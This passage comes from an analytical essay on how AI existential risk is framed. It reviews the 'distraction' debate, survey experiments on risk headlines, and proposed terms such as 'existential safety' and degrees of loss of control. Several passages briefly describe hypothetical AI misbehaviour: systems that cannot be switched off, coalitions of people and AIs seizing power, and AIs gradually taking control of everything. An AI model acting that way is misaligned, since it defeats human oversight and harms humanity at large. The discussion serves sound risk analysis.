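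These events are consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with sincere worry and a reluctance to fall behind competitors. Kayser-Bril offers no internal documents, and says that a secret agreement is less likely than executives simply noticing that the story worked. His timeline is also too simple. He says that American government documents from 2016 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, but the White House report of that year had raised the possibility of human extinction. Altman had published his warning about extinction in 2015, long before there was an AI Act to weaken. AlgorithmWatch's own *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a milder position than the article, accepting that long-term risks deserve serious attention but objecting to artificial general intelligence as the sole focus.

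Swoboda and colleagues set out the complaint as a formal argument. It begins with four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public debate towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

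The argument then holds that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives signed the extinction statement alongside academics, politicians and others who had nothing to sell. Companies still respond to present failures, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

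They also deny that attention is always zero-sum, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data helps with a present harm but may do little about extinction. Their evidence shows that politicians did not abandon present harms, but not how much more politicians might have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so the group was not entirely detached from the dispute.

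The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total.

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

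Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

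The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. They didn't lower people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, although the Study 3 rise could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. In every group in Study 3, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

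One result did point towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger Study 3, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together the results count against the idea that readers who worry about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation.

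The experiments are weaker evidence about governments. Participants read five headlines, answered straight away and could rate every danger highly, while a minister with a fixed budget has to choose which dangers to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

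The experiments also cannot settle the choice between misuse and misalignment, because the distraction debate divides dangers by when they happen. Misuse includes both present harms, such as fake pornography, and future ones, such as an engineered pandemic. Unintended behaviour also includes both, from a biased loan program to a system that nobody can switch off. Even if talk of extinction took no attention from deepfakes, calling bioweapons existential might still take money from alignment research.

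The two sides of the distraction debate may also have more in common than they think. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms can make other existential risks worse, which would give people who fear extinction a reason to care about those harms.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether the wider meaning changes how officials choose between misuse and misalignment. Such an experiment would give officials the same briefing about bioweapons and loss of control, using "existential" in the strict sense for half of them and the wide sense for the rest. Each official would then divide a fixed sum between the two dangers.

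### Replacement terms

Several researchers have proposed clearer vocabulary, and each proposal repairs a different fault.

| Proposed term | Meaning | What it would fix | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Existential risk", for extinction only | Nobody survives | Arguments about which futures are as bad as extinction | Permanent ruin that people survive |
| "Societal-scale risk" | Very bad outcomes short of extinction | The temptation to call every large disaster existential | Whether the harm is permanent |
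| "Existential safety" | Keeping humanity in existence | The use of "AI safety" as a polite name for preventing extinction | What causes the danger |
| Deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control | Three degrees, by severity and persistence | The use of one phrase for a brief failure and an irreversible one | Misuse |
| "Misaligned coalition" | People and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately | Arguments about whether a person or a machine is in charge | Disasters in which nobody seeks power |

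Andrew Critch favours the first three. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes him on how researchers around 2015 and 2016 began saying "AI safety" when they meant preventing extinction, because it was hard to discuss bad outcomes at all. By 2020 this had led to odd claims, such as that keeping a self-driving car on the road "is not really AI safety". The term "existential safety" would leave "safety" available for ordinary accidents. Yudkowsky and Alondra Nelson would also have had less to disagree about, since he could have kept a name for preventing extinction while she used "safety" broadly. "Societal-scale risk" is less precise, because Critch uses it for outcomes short of extinction, while the 2023 extinction statement used it for a group that included extinction from AI.

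Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Stix and colleagues that divides loss of control into three degrees. A deviation does little harm and people can stop it. A bounded loss does severe harm but people can still end it, while a strict loss is both severe and very hard to end. These terms would have been useful to Andy Burnham, because his principle that humans must always keep control covers all three. Only a strict loss could be existential, and only if it affected humanity as a whole.

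*Reframing AGI Threat Models* goes furthest, proposing to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. It argues that as AI systems become more independent, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After the first instruction, the system may look just like one that chose the goal on its own. The paper suggests sorting threats by the size of the group behind them instead. For example, publishing a model openly might help a small terrorist group build a biological weapon, but it might also help everyone else defend against a government that is building one.

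The term "misaligned coalition" would suit police or monitors who have to stop an attack before they know who is directing it. It would serve a research funder badly, because retraining a model and arresting a human conspirator address different problems.

Some disasters would have no coalition behind them. AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* imagines a businessman, Bob, who buys an AI system to plan strategy because his firm will struggle without one. Other firms buy them for the same reason. After several hundred years the systems control everything, and they put all the universe's resources into thriving 21st-century businesses. AI Impacts asks whether this is misuse, misalignment or an accident. Nobody attacked anyone and each system did what its buyer wanted, but the future is worthless. Bostrom's original definition would include this outcome even if people survived, whereas a casualty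 count or a definition limited to extinction would not.
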